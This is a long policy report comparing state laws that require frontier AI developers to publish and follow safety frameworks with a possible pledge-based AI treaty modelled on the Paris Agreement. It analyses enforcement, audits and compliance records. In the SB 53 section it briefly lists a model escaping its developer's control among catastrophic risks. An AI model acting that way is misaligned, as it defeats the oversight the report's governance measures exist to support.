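# Do findings about legally required AI company safety frameworks apply to states' self-set treaty pledges?

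## Company safety frameworks, national pledges and the step between them

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Leading companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws requiring the largest developers to write, publish and follow one. The laws specify what subjects a framework must cover but leave most of its content to the company.

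The Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, works similarly. Each state that joins writes its own pledge, and the binding duties mostly concern how states prepare, update and report on their pledges, not how much they promise. Some writers want an AI treaty on this pattern. No such treaty exists, so nobody can observe how states would behave under it, and the companies' behavior is an obvious alternative source of evidence. Whether that evidence applies to states depends on why the companies acted as they did and whether the same causes would affect governments.

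### SB 53 and its relatives

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such models and whose gross revenues, including those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

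That company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing its approach to ten matters. These include the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the resulting safeguards, the use of third parties to assess both, the security of unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), and the risks of the company's own internal use of its models. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

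Within those limits, the company has a great deal of freedom. The act refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" but does not fix where a threshold should lie or what must happen when a model crosses it. Moses (2026) wrote in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* in November 2026 that nothing sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

The company sets this content itself, but it also has procedural duties, which are binding obligations to publish, report or update that leave the content open. It must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule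 of its choosing, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them.

A company may choose its promises, but the words "comply with" require it to keep them. The penalty clause, reprinted in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, lists a company's failure to comply with its own framework among the violations, so the framework is in effect law for that company.

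In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the design as one in which companies, which hold much of the expertise, devise their own risk management while public bodies check their claims. They treat SB 53 chiefly as a way to produce evidence about AI risk for later policy. The law could therefore work as they hope, by adding useful information to the public record, before it makes any model safer.

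New York's RAISE Act is a close variant of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that align the two and give enforcement to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). From January 2027, large developers will have to implement, publish and follow frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which is built on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its one large addition is an audit requirement, which no California law has. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that from January 2028 large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance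 every year.

The European Union achieves something similar by different means. Its AI Act puts binding duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to meet those duties, which includes having a safety and security framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found four measures in all of them: a framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The European scheme covers more models than any American state law, and more kinds of harm, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

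### The Paris cycle

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, governments negotiated binding emissions targets together. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that these strict common targets likely kept out some large polluters, including the United States. The Paris Agreement replaced this approach by letting each country choose its own target, and it now has more than 190 parties.

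The Paris Agreement uses pledge and review, in which states set their own commitments and then report on them for others to examine. Each party submits a new climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), every five years. Under the treaty, each pledge is expected to go further than the last. Every two years, the party reports on its emissions and progress. Technical experts review the report, and other governments may ask questions about it. Every five years, the parties assess how far their combined efforts fall short of the treaty's temperature goals, and they are supposed to use the result when writing their next pledges.

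Under Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, each party "shall" prepare, communicate and maintain successive pledges (NDCs), and Article 13 similarly requires parties to report. Parties must also pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving their pledges, but the treaty does not oblige them to hit their targets or to choose demanding ones. Even the provision on economy-wide emission cuts by rich countries uses "should" rather than "shall".

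| | SB 53, for large AI developers | Paris Agreement, for states |
|---|---|---|
| Self-set content | Thresholds and safeguards, within ten required topics | Target and measures |
| Updating | Yearly review; changes published with reasons within 30 days | New pledge every five years |
| Reporting | With each new frontier model; internal-use summaries, by default every three months | Every two years |
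| Examination by others | State agencies; no compulsory outside audit | Expert review and questions from other governments |
| Duty to carry out what the document promises | Yes | Only a duty to pursue measures aimed at the target |

The procedural duties match fairly well on paper. The wide gap is in the last row, where California requires a company to follow the framework it wrote.

### Who wants pledges for AI

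The most direct recent appeal came from Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain. In *What AI Governance Demands*, Palacio (2026) called for a system of trust based on verification, wider than national regulation and more flexible than a classic treaty. The full text, also published in Pearls and Irritations as *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, takes voluntary commitments, mutual pressure, regular updates and broad participation from the climate treaty. But the proposal goes well beyond the Paris Agreement and borrows heavily from nuclear arms control. It adds common thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reporting, independent testing of dangerous systems, and political bodies that can impose consequences on those who ignore their commitments.

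*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* draws on a closer precedent for national pledges, the Paris Agreement. It argues that imposing goals from above does not bring more countries in, while leaving countries completely free to set their own does not bring results. It therefore proposes a hybrid of voluntary commitments, peer accountability and shared global goals. It concludes that the Paris model can carry over to AI if countries phase it in, make allowances for developing nations and provide technical help, and it favours separate arrangements for separate domains. This is also an extrapolation, but from carbon to AI with states as the parties throughout, whereas the argument from company frameworks stays within AI and moves from companies to states.

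Most proposed AI treaties do not rely on pledges that states set for themselves. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most set a common threshold for the computing power used in training, anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, above which special rules apply to everyone. Some authors in their review prefer a framework convention, a treaty that begins with loosely specified obligations and adds detail through later protocols, as the UN climate convention of the 1990s did. The parties decide that detail jointly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is furthest from self-set pledges. It proposes fixed limits on training and includes verification because the parties do not trust each other. A coalition led by the United States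 and China would verify compliance by tracking AI chips.

Some people who know the climate model oppose using it for AI. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, calls the Paris Agreement a meagre pact whose core emissions terms are not binding, notes that it took 21 years of conferences to reach, and urges governments to start on enforceable AI agreements at once. According to Harvard International Review, states may pledge too little because they expect no consequences, or pledge more than they can deliver, and governments may hesitate to criticise others for fear of drawing attention to their own record. However, a strictly binding treaty without the main AI powers would regulate very little.

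CSIS quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as offering its Frontier Model Transparency Framework for use "at the federal, state, or international level". At every level, the framework's duties fall on the largest developers. An international version would be a common rule for companies, which many states might adopt. It would not ask governments to make promises about their own conduct, so the proposal does not express support for national pledges.

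In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), governments affirmed a "common responsibility" for safe AI and observed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The declaration is dated 10 November and is unrelated to the climate treaty. Its general statements could support either common limits or national pledges.

### The inference in steps

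Someone who wants to use the company evidence in favour of a pledge-based treaty has to argue roughly as follows.

1. A legal duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework produced certain results among AI companies.
2. Under a pledge-based treaty, states would face a similar duty.
3. So similar results should follow among states.

The first premise is a causal claim, and it is hard to establish. California's legislature recorded in SB 53 that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, and CSIS found that bills mirroring that practice passed while stricter ones failed. If a company published a framework both before and after the law, the law may have changed nothing. "Results" is also ambiguous, because a company can publish an untruthful framework, publish a truthful one that promises little, or keep every promise without reducing risk much.

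The second premise depends on the word "similar". A treaty that copied Paris would require states to publish their pledges and report on them, but not to comply with them. Its drafters could add a duty to comply, but the treaty would then differ from Paris and would probably have fewer signatories.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without the further premise that the duty would work on states through the same mechanism as it worked on companies. People seldom state this premise, but the argument depends mostly on it.

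### How to test the step

In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie ask what one must know to get from "it worked there" to "it will work here". They argue that a policy almost never produces its effect alone. It also needs other factors, which they call support factors and this report calls supporting conditions. For example, a sound experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s found that smaller classes raised pupils' scores there. When California cut class sizes across the whole state in 1996, the gains were disappointing. Small classes had worked in Tennessee partly because schools had good teachers and adequate space, while California's schools suddenly needed thousands of extra teachers and rooms.

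A finding therefore transfers to a new setting only if the cause that produced it and the conditions supporting that cause are also present there.

Applying the rule raises a difficulty that Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book on extrapolation in biology and social science. Anyone who knew enough about the new setting to show that it resembles the old one in every relevant way would no longer need the old evidence. Researchers can avoid the circle by tracing the process by which the cause produces its effect, and comparing the two settings only at the stages where they are likely to differ, or at later stages where any earlier difference would show up. Toxicologists do this when they decide whether rats or mice are the better guide to what a poison does in people, by looking at the steps in metabolism where species are known to diverge.

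A duty to publish a safety framework might change a company's behavior in several steps. The duty takes effect, staff draft the framework, and the company publishes it. Outsiders compare it with what they can find out, and someone has the power to impose consequences for a broken promise. The company expects this and behaves differently. A ministry can draft and publish a pledge in much the same way. For states, problems are more likely in the later steps, where outsiders check the pledge and someone imposes consequences for breaking it.

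Suppose a company's first draft says "we test all our models thoroughly for dangerous capabilities", and the published version instead lists the tests and the point at which each is run. The published text alone doesn't show why the company made the change, and whether the finding transfers to national pledges depends on the reason. The company's lawyers may have feared that the attorney general would sue over a misleading statement. In that case the cause is the legal ban on such statements, and its supporting conditions include a prosecutor with the power to sue and some prospect of getting at the facts. A ministry drafting a national pledge would have no such prosecutor to fear, so the finding would not transfer. Alternatively, the engineers may have discovered, when they had to write the sentence down, that they disagreed about what "thoroughly" meant, and then settled it. In that case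 the supporting conditions are technical knowledge and a need to agree on a text. A competent ministry could have both, so the finding might well transfer.

If a condition that supported good behaviour by companies is missing for states, the company evidence gives no reason to expect states to behave well, but it does not show that they will behave badly. A government might still report candidly for its own reasons, such as its standing among its neighbours. Failures also have causes and supporting conditions, some of which states may share. For example, a company might weaken its safeguards because a rival is about to overtake it, and governments have rivals too. Some discouraging findings could therefore transfer more easily than encouraging ones.

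### Where companies and states may differ

Seven differences seem likely to matter.

- California's attorney general can take a developer to court whether or not the developer agrees, while the Paris Agreement gives nobody comparable power over a state.
- SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a government that misleads its treaty partners seldom faces a legal penalty for it.
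- People whom a company's product harms can try to sue for damages, whereas state immunity keeps many claims against foreign governments out of court.
- Shareholders can sell when a company's safety claims look doubtful, and a state has no shareholders.
- A developer that redacts its published framework must normally describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years, but a government largely decides for itself what to keep secret.
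- A government may own, fund or depend on the very developer that its pledge ought to restrain.
- Illinois will compel large developers to submit to a yearly outside audit, while inspectors generally enter a country only on terms that its government has accepted.

### Three comparisons

A developer under SB 53 differs from a state under a pledge treaty both in being a company and in facing an enforcer, meaning a body with legal power to investigate a party and penalise it without its consent. If the results for the two differ, we can't tell which of these differences was responsible. It helps to find cases that change only one of them at a time.

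A natural first step is to compare how AI companies behave with and without an enforcer. In May 2024, leading AI companies (20, by CSIS's count) signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about managing severe risks. Since January 2026, SB 53 has legally backed much the same kind of promises from the largest developers. If their conduct changed when the law took effect, that is some evidence that legal force matters, though not conclusive, because models also became far more capable over the same period and drew more public attention. If their conduct did not change, good frameworks may depend on something other than legal force that states could have too.

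Fewer governments than companies face an enforcer, but some do. The European Commission, for example, can take an EU member state to the Court of Justice, which can fine it. Such cases let us compare governments with companies when both face an enforcer. If these governments write honest plans and carry them out about as well as companies do, the main thing missing from a pledge treaty would be the enforcer. If they do much worse, something about governments themselves would be part of the problem, and a court would not fully solve it. The comparison is subject to selection bias, because governments that accept a common court have usually tied themselves to one another in many other ways, and those ties may explain part of their good behaviour.

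States whose pledges no one enforces are the closest match to what a pledge-based AI treaty would create, and the parties to the Paris Agreement are the largest group of them. Applying their record to AI means generalizing from climate policy, though not from companies to states. Perlo gives two reasons for caution. Climate diplomacy has not involved national security fears like those provoked by the AI race between the United States and China. And while every large economy emits greenhouse gases, only a few countries control the most advanced AI, so a single refusal to pledge or false report could matter far more.

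## What the law puts behind each promise

The harm done by a broken pledge or a false report depends partly on what anyone can lawfully do about it. One California official can sue a large AI developer that breaks its own framework. If a state neglects its duties under the Paris Agreement, a committee of twelve experts can write to the state and publish its findings. Companies are also subject to older laws with heavier penalties, and governments sometimes have to answer to their own courts.

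### Enforcement

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer risks a civil penalty if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report a critical safety incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation was. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Someone who discovers that a company skipped a promised test has no claim to the penalty, and neither does a competitor that paid to run the same test.

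The act itself creates a private right to sue only for whistleblowers. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can sue if the company punishes them for reporting a serious danger or a violation. Once they show that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

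A million dollars is very little money to these companies. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $75,000 a minute. At that rate, it took in the maximum penalty of $1 million in a little over 13 minutes. According to Latham & Watkins, Illinois has the same cap for a first violation and a cap of $3 million, or about 40 minutes of OpenAI's revenue, for later ones. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a general-purpose model provider's worldwide annual turnover, which would be $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in turnover.

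California's SB 53 caps the penalty for each violation but gives no rule for counting violations. A company that skipped a promised test on ten models may have committed ten violations or only one. Even if each model counts separately, the total penalty is small. Suppose a company gains $5 million by skipping a test and releasing a model sooner, and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught. The attorney general would have to prove 25 violations, at the maximum penalty for each, before the expected fine matched the gain.

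So if SB 53 has changed how companies behave, the fine is an unlikely explanation, and the prospect of an investigation is a more plausible one. The law's text contains no new right to enter a laboratory or demand its files, although Ziosi and colleagues see checking by public bodies in it. It mostly creates channels for companies and employees to report through. The power to demand files comes from California's Government Code, which lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, subpoena documents and testimony. SB 53 gives the attorney general a new reason to use that power, because a company that breaks its framework now breaks state law. A lawsuit would then expose internal emails and test logs and put executives under oath. Other people could use that evidence to sue for much larger sums.

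If this is right, adding a fine like California's to a treaty would achieve almost nothing. The treaty would need something like subpoena power, which governments are far less willing to grant one another.

The Paris Agreement provides no such power. Article 15 sets up a compliance committee that must work in a manner that is "transparent, non-adversarial and non-punitive". Under rules the parties adopted in Katowice in 2018, the committee opens a case on its own initiative in a few situations, chiefly when a state has no current pledge or has failed to file a mandatory report. It can then talk to the government, recommend an action plan or issue a finding of fact. It cannot impose penalties or assess what a pledge contains, so a weak pledge filed on time will not lead to a published finding.

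### False statements

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban covers any "statement", so it applies to blog posts and confidential submissions as well as the framework itself.

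The ban on false statements has an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions, so the exception covers neither an absurd claim that an executive sincerely believed nor a plausible lie. It also applies only to that ban. A company that reasonably but wrongly believed it had run a promised test has a defence for saying it did, but the text gives it no similar defence for failing to run the test.

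The first ban applies to frontier developers of any size, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. A start-up that had trained a frontier model but had less than $500 million in revenue could break the ban without risking the act's penalty.

A more serious weakness is that a company can avoid false statements by promising less. "We test where appropriate" is much harder to disprove than a list of tests with dates. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, points out that a company could lawfully announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Governments would face the same temptation if a treaty punished false reports but let them choose their own pledges.

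Older laws also apply to the same statements, and their penalties can add up to more. California's Unfair Competition Law allows the state to seek up to $2,500 per violation for unlawful or deceptive business practices, and a court can count each misleading brochure as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a companion law on false advertising, at $1,250 a violation, for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The federal consumer regulator can also act against deceptive claims.

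Private plaintiffs can also use the Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court held in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) that they may sometimes base such a claim on a breach of another statute, even if that statute gives them no right to sue. Whether a customer could do this with SB 53 is an open question. Only the attorney general can seek the act's penalties, but the act also preserves remedies under existing law.

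Under the federal securities rule 10b-5, investors who bought or sold a company's securities can recover losses caused by its material misstatement if it acted knowingly or recklessly. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones. A company selling shares to the public can also be liable for a false registration statement without proof of intent. Damages depend on how far the price moved, so they can be thousands of times SB 53's cap. Vagueness helps the company here too, since courts often dismiss general safety assurances as statements no reasonable investor would rely on.

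States have a duty to report accurately, but very little enforces it. Article 4 of the Paris Agreement requires parties to promote accuracy and completeness when they account for their pledges, and Article 13 requires emissions inventories that follow agreed methods. General treaty law also requires parties to carry out their obligations in good faith. A government that knowingly filed false figures would probably breach all of these duties. But the agreement sets no penalty for a breach, and Article 13 requires its reporting system to operate in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner".

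### Liability for harm

People injured by an AI model can try to sue its developer for negligence or, sometimes, for selling a defective product. SB 53 leaves those claims in place and may strengthen them. A plaintiff's lawyer could show a jury the company's framework as a written record of which risks it foresaw and which precautions it thought necessary. California law also presumes negligence when breaking a statute causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. Courts have not settled whether breaking a self-written framework would qualify.

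Tort law has limits as a protection against catastrophic risk. It acts after the injury, and the victim has to trace the harm to the developer. A company also cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so any damage beyond that amount costs it nothing extra.

The nearest equivalent for governments is the law of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in its 2001 articles. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop and make full reparation for the injury, which can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or formally acknowledging the wrong. A private company's conduct does not normally count as the state's own, but a government can still breach its own duty by failing to control the company.

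Other states enforce a state's treaty pledges. An injured state may take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations to the wrongdoer in proportion to the injury. This works better against weak states than strong ones.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied these rules to climate change in a unanimous advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. The court held that the Paris Agreement limits a state's discretion over the content of its pledge, contrary to a common view. Each pledge must reflect the state's highest possible ambition and go beyond the last one, and the state must use due diligence to choose a pledge capable of contributing adequately to the treaty's temperature goal. A state is in breach if it fails to prepare, communicate or maintain a pledge, because these are obligations of result. Pursuing measures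 to achieve the pledge is an obligation of conduct, which a state can meet by trying diligently even if it misses its target.

The judges also found that customary international law requires all states, including those outside the climate treaties, to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state can breach that duty by failing to regulate private emitters. It owes reparation only if its wrongful act has a sufficiently direct and certain causal link to the injury.

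On paper, then, a state that sets itself a negligible climate pledge may be breaking the law, whereas SB 53 does not make it illegal for a company to have a negligible framework. But advisory opinions are not binding, and the court can decide a dispute between two states only if both have consented. Neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction.

It is also unclear how much of this reasoning would apply to AI. The judges could measure pledges against the temperature goal, using decades of agreed science about what that goal requires. Under an AI treaty with no shared numerical goal, a court would have much less to measure pledges against, and a government could defend almost any pledge as its best effort.

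### Audits

SB 53 does not require companies to submit to an outside audit, although the law is often summed up as "trust but verify." It requires a company only to describe its approach to using outside evaluators and to report how far they took part. A company could lawfully report that they took no part, provided that its framework had promised nothing more.

The legislature considered requiring annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, but the enacted law does not include that requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, describes the proposed amendments, which would have delayed the audits so that an auditing industry could grow. Auditors would have had access to whatever materials they reasonably needed, and the attorney general would have received the results, according to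 the committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 offers "disclosure of intentions" where verified compliance is necessary. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects that without outside verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

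Illinois kept the audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the first state to require one every year. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, according to the California Assembly committee. The resulting report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain material deviations, assess internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency agency can read it, while the public gets a high-level summary. (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* describes the published version as a redacted report.)

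These audits check compliance, so an auditor can find that a company ran every test it promised without having to decide whether the tests were any good.

California has since begun to build the profession that such audits need. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set requirements for auditors, though StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) misleadingly calls them new audit requirements. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that can verify AI systems, and AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits it covers. Neither law adds an annual audit to SB 53. Business groups had told the California Assembly committee that AI auditing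 was "virtually non-existent" as a field, with no settled standards for the work or the people doing it.

California's AI companies now choose most of their own safety commitments, but that may change. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California in November, presents recommendations for baseline standards set by the state, compulsory independent testing throughout training and deployment, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the legislature adopts the recommendations, the companies will no longer choose most of their commitments, and their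 later behaviour will be weaker evidence about a treaty in which states choose their own.

The Paris Agreement relies on technical experts instead of auditors to review governments' reports, and these reviewers sometimes visit the country. Like the Illinois auditors, they check compliance with the rules, and the parties have expressly forbidden them to judge whether a pledge is adequate. The main difference is that the reviewers can question a government but have no right to search its records.

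### Changing the promise and leaving

Under SB 53, a California developer can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. It has 30 days to publish a change, so the public may not learn that a safeguard is gone until weeks after the company dropped it. The company must also publish a justification, but the law doesn't require a good one. After the change, the company only has to follow the weaker framework, although it remains liable for earlier violations.

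The company cannot so easily escape the duty to have a framework. It would have to fall below the revenue threshold or leave California's jurisdiction. Companies could also lobby Congress, since federal law overrides SB 53 where the two conflict.

States are in nearly the opposite position. Article 4 lets a state adjust its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", and lawyers disagree about whether this rules out weakening the pledge. But Article 28 lets a state leave the treaty altogether. Once the treaty has been in force for a state for three years, the state may give written notice, without reasons, and it is out a year later. The United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026. A state that leaves still owes reparation for earlier breaches, and customary law continues to apply to it.

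Negotiators who design a treaty's reviews and penalties know that an offended government can walk out, which affects how demanding the treaty can be. California's attorney general has to worry about companies moving away, but a company may gain little by moving if it still does business in the state.

### Judges at home

Governments sometimes lose climate cases in their own courts. In the best-known case, the Dutch environmental group Urgenda sued the Netherlands for doing too little to cut emissions. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, a larger cut than the government was on course to make. The judges relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The order carried no fine. The government took several measures, including closing a coal-fired power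 station early. Emissions in 2020 were about 25 percent below the 1990 level, though the pandemic contributed considerably to that result.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a different approach in 2021, holding that the national climate law was partly unconstitutional because it did not adequately specify emissions cuts after 2030. The court reasoned that the steep cuts needed after that date would put almost every freedom involving emissions at risk. It gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to fix the law. Parliament acted within months, raising the 2030 reduction target from 55 to 65 percent and moving the climate neutrality date from 2050 to 2045.

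Both courts relied on rights that already bound their governments, rather than enforcing the Paris pledges themselves, and used the climate treaties to help work out what those rights required. The result can be very different where judges have no such rights to rely on, or where the rules on who can sue are stricter. The AI pledges that would matter most are those of the US and China. In 2020, a US federal appeals court threw out *Juliana v. United States*, a comparable case by young Americans, because it found that courts could not provide the remedy they wanted. In China, no court can strike down national legislation.

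### Does the missing enforcer matter so much?

In the Dutch case, a court with no soldiers and no budget to withhold told a government what to do, and the government largely did it. Goldsmith and Levinson (2009), in *Law for States*, built a theory around cases of this kind. A constitution is domestic law, but like international law it has no police force above the state to enforce it, so it doesn't fit the usual contrast between domestic and international law. Courts are themselves part of the government they are supposed to restrain. Goldsmith and Levinson therefore group constitutional and international law together as "public law", the law that governs states, and contrast both with the ordinary law that states apply to people and firms.

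They collect several explanations for why governments obey public law anyway. Often powerful people don't object to what the rule requires. In other cases restraint benefits those in power over time, as when a governing party respects its opponents' freedom of speech because it expects to lose an election one day. Officials may also prefer an imperfect settled rule to constant fights over what the rule is, or they may come to believe in it. Scholars of international relations give much the same explanations for why states keep treaties.

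By this argument, the lack of an enforcer does not in itself prevent a pledge treaty from having an effect, since constitutions have effects without one.

Goldsmith and Levinson's argument narrows the gap between treaties and constitutions much more than the gap between companies and states. SB 53 binds AI companies through ordinary domestic law, which they distinguish from the treaties and constitutions that bind governments. They call the state's enforcement machinery "an indisputably significant part of the explanation" for why people obey ordinary law, but take no position on how well public law works. They also suggest that treaties may be harder to sustain than constitutions, because nations' interests differ more than those of groups within a country.

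Of their explanations, repeated cooperation seems the most promising for AI, and a simple model shows what it depends on. Let R be what a state gains each year while everyone reports honestly, T its gain in a year of cheating, and P its yearly gain after cooperation has collapsed. Let q be the chance each year that others catch the cheating, and δ the weight the state gives to next year compared with this one. If the others stop cooperating for good once they catch a cheat, honesty pays when

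δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R).

With R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, an 11 percent yearly chance of detection is just about enough to deter cheating, without any court or fine. But if the value of a secret lead in AI raised T to 25, even certain detection would not be enough. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why some treaties may work without an enforcer and others may fail. They also make the ability to detect cheating more important than any formal penalty, which is roughly what the calculation for California's $1 million cap showed.

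### One false sentence in two systems

Suppose a developer's framework contains the sentence "We test every frontier model for biological-weapons risks before our own staff use it." In a hurry, the company gives staff a new model three weeks before testing it for these risks. It then repeats the sentence in its next confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services.

The company has broken its framework and made a false statement about complying with it. If these count as two violations, the maximum penalty is $2 million. If the employee who wrote the summary relied on an internal log that was usually accurate, the good-faith exception may excuse the false statement, but the company is still liable for the late test.

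Someone would first have to discover the lapse. Outsiders cannot check such summaries because California's public-records law exempts them. An employee could report the lapse with legal protection, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor could compare the testing records with the framework. The attorney general could then subpoena the log, and investors might also sue if the company had told them the same thing. Meanwhile, the company could change the sentence to "usually within a month of first use", publish a reason, and face no further liability for delays of that length.

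A country could make the same promise in a national pledge under an AI treaty that copies the Paris Agreement's rules: "We test every frontier model for biological-weapons risks before our own agencies use it." Its defence ministry might then start using a model three weeks before the tests are done, and the government's next report might repeat the claim.

The early use may not breach the treaty, because the government only has to pursue measures aimed at fulfilling its pledge, and a working testing programme with one lapse might satisfy that. The false report probably does breach the duty to report accurately and in good faith. But the expert reviewers rely on what the government sends them, including its answers to any questions about testing dates. The Paris committee can take up "significant and persistent" departures from the reporting rules only if the government concerned agrees,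 and a single false sentence would hardly count as persistent.

Another country might learn the truth from its spies. It could then protest or withhold cooperation, but it could go to court only if the government had accepted that court's jurisdiction. Members of parliament could ask questions, but the ministry might refuse to answer on security grounds. An official who leaked the log could be prosecuted, although California law protects a company employee who does the same.

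The gap is narrower if the pledge is about companies, such as "We require every developer in our territory to test its frontier models before its own staff use them." Other governments can read the law that imposes the requirement, and developers and their employees know whether anyone enforces it. The government also has the powers over those developers that California has over its own. Evidence about how companies respond to SB 53 would apply fairly directly to the companies under the pledge. It would not show whether the government would keep enforcing its law when a domestic developer is falling behind a foreign rival.

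## What AI companies did before and after publication became a legal duty

AI companies made public safety promises for about two and a half years before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law's penalties cannot be the reason for anything the companies did then and still do now.

Comparing the two periods is flawed because companies in the voluntary period could see laws coming. They told the White House in 2023 that they would keep their promises until regulation covered the same issues, and in 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. A company might have published a framework partly to show that a law was unnecessary. Governments under a pledge treaty have no legislature above them, so even the companies' voluntary record may depend on a threat that states don't face.

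### Promises to the White House

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models could do.

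Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

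The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The lowest average for any commitment was 17 percent, for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent instead, but eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7 percent cannot average more than 20.8.)

A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that guarded its model weights well but did not disclose how would score the same as one that left them unprotected. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

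Companies did best on promises that already served their interests. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government, and no company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

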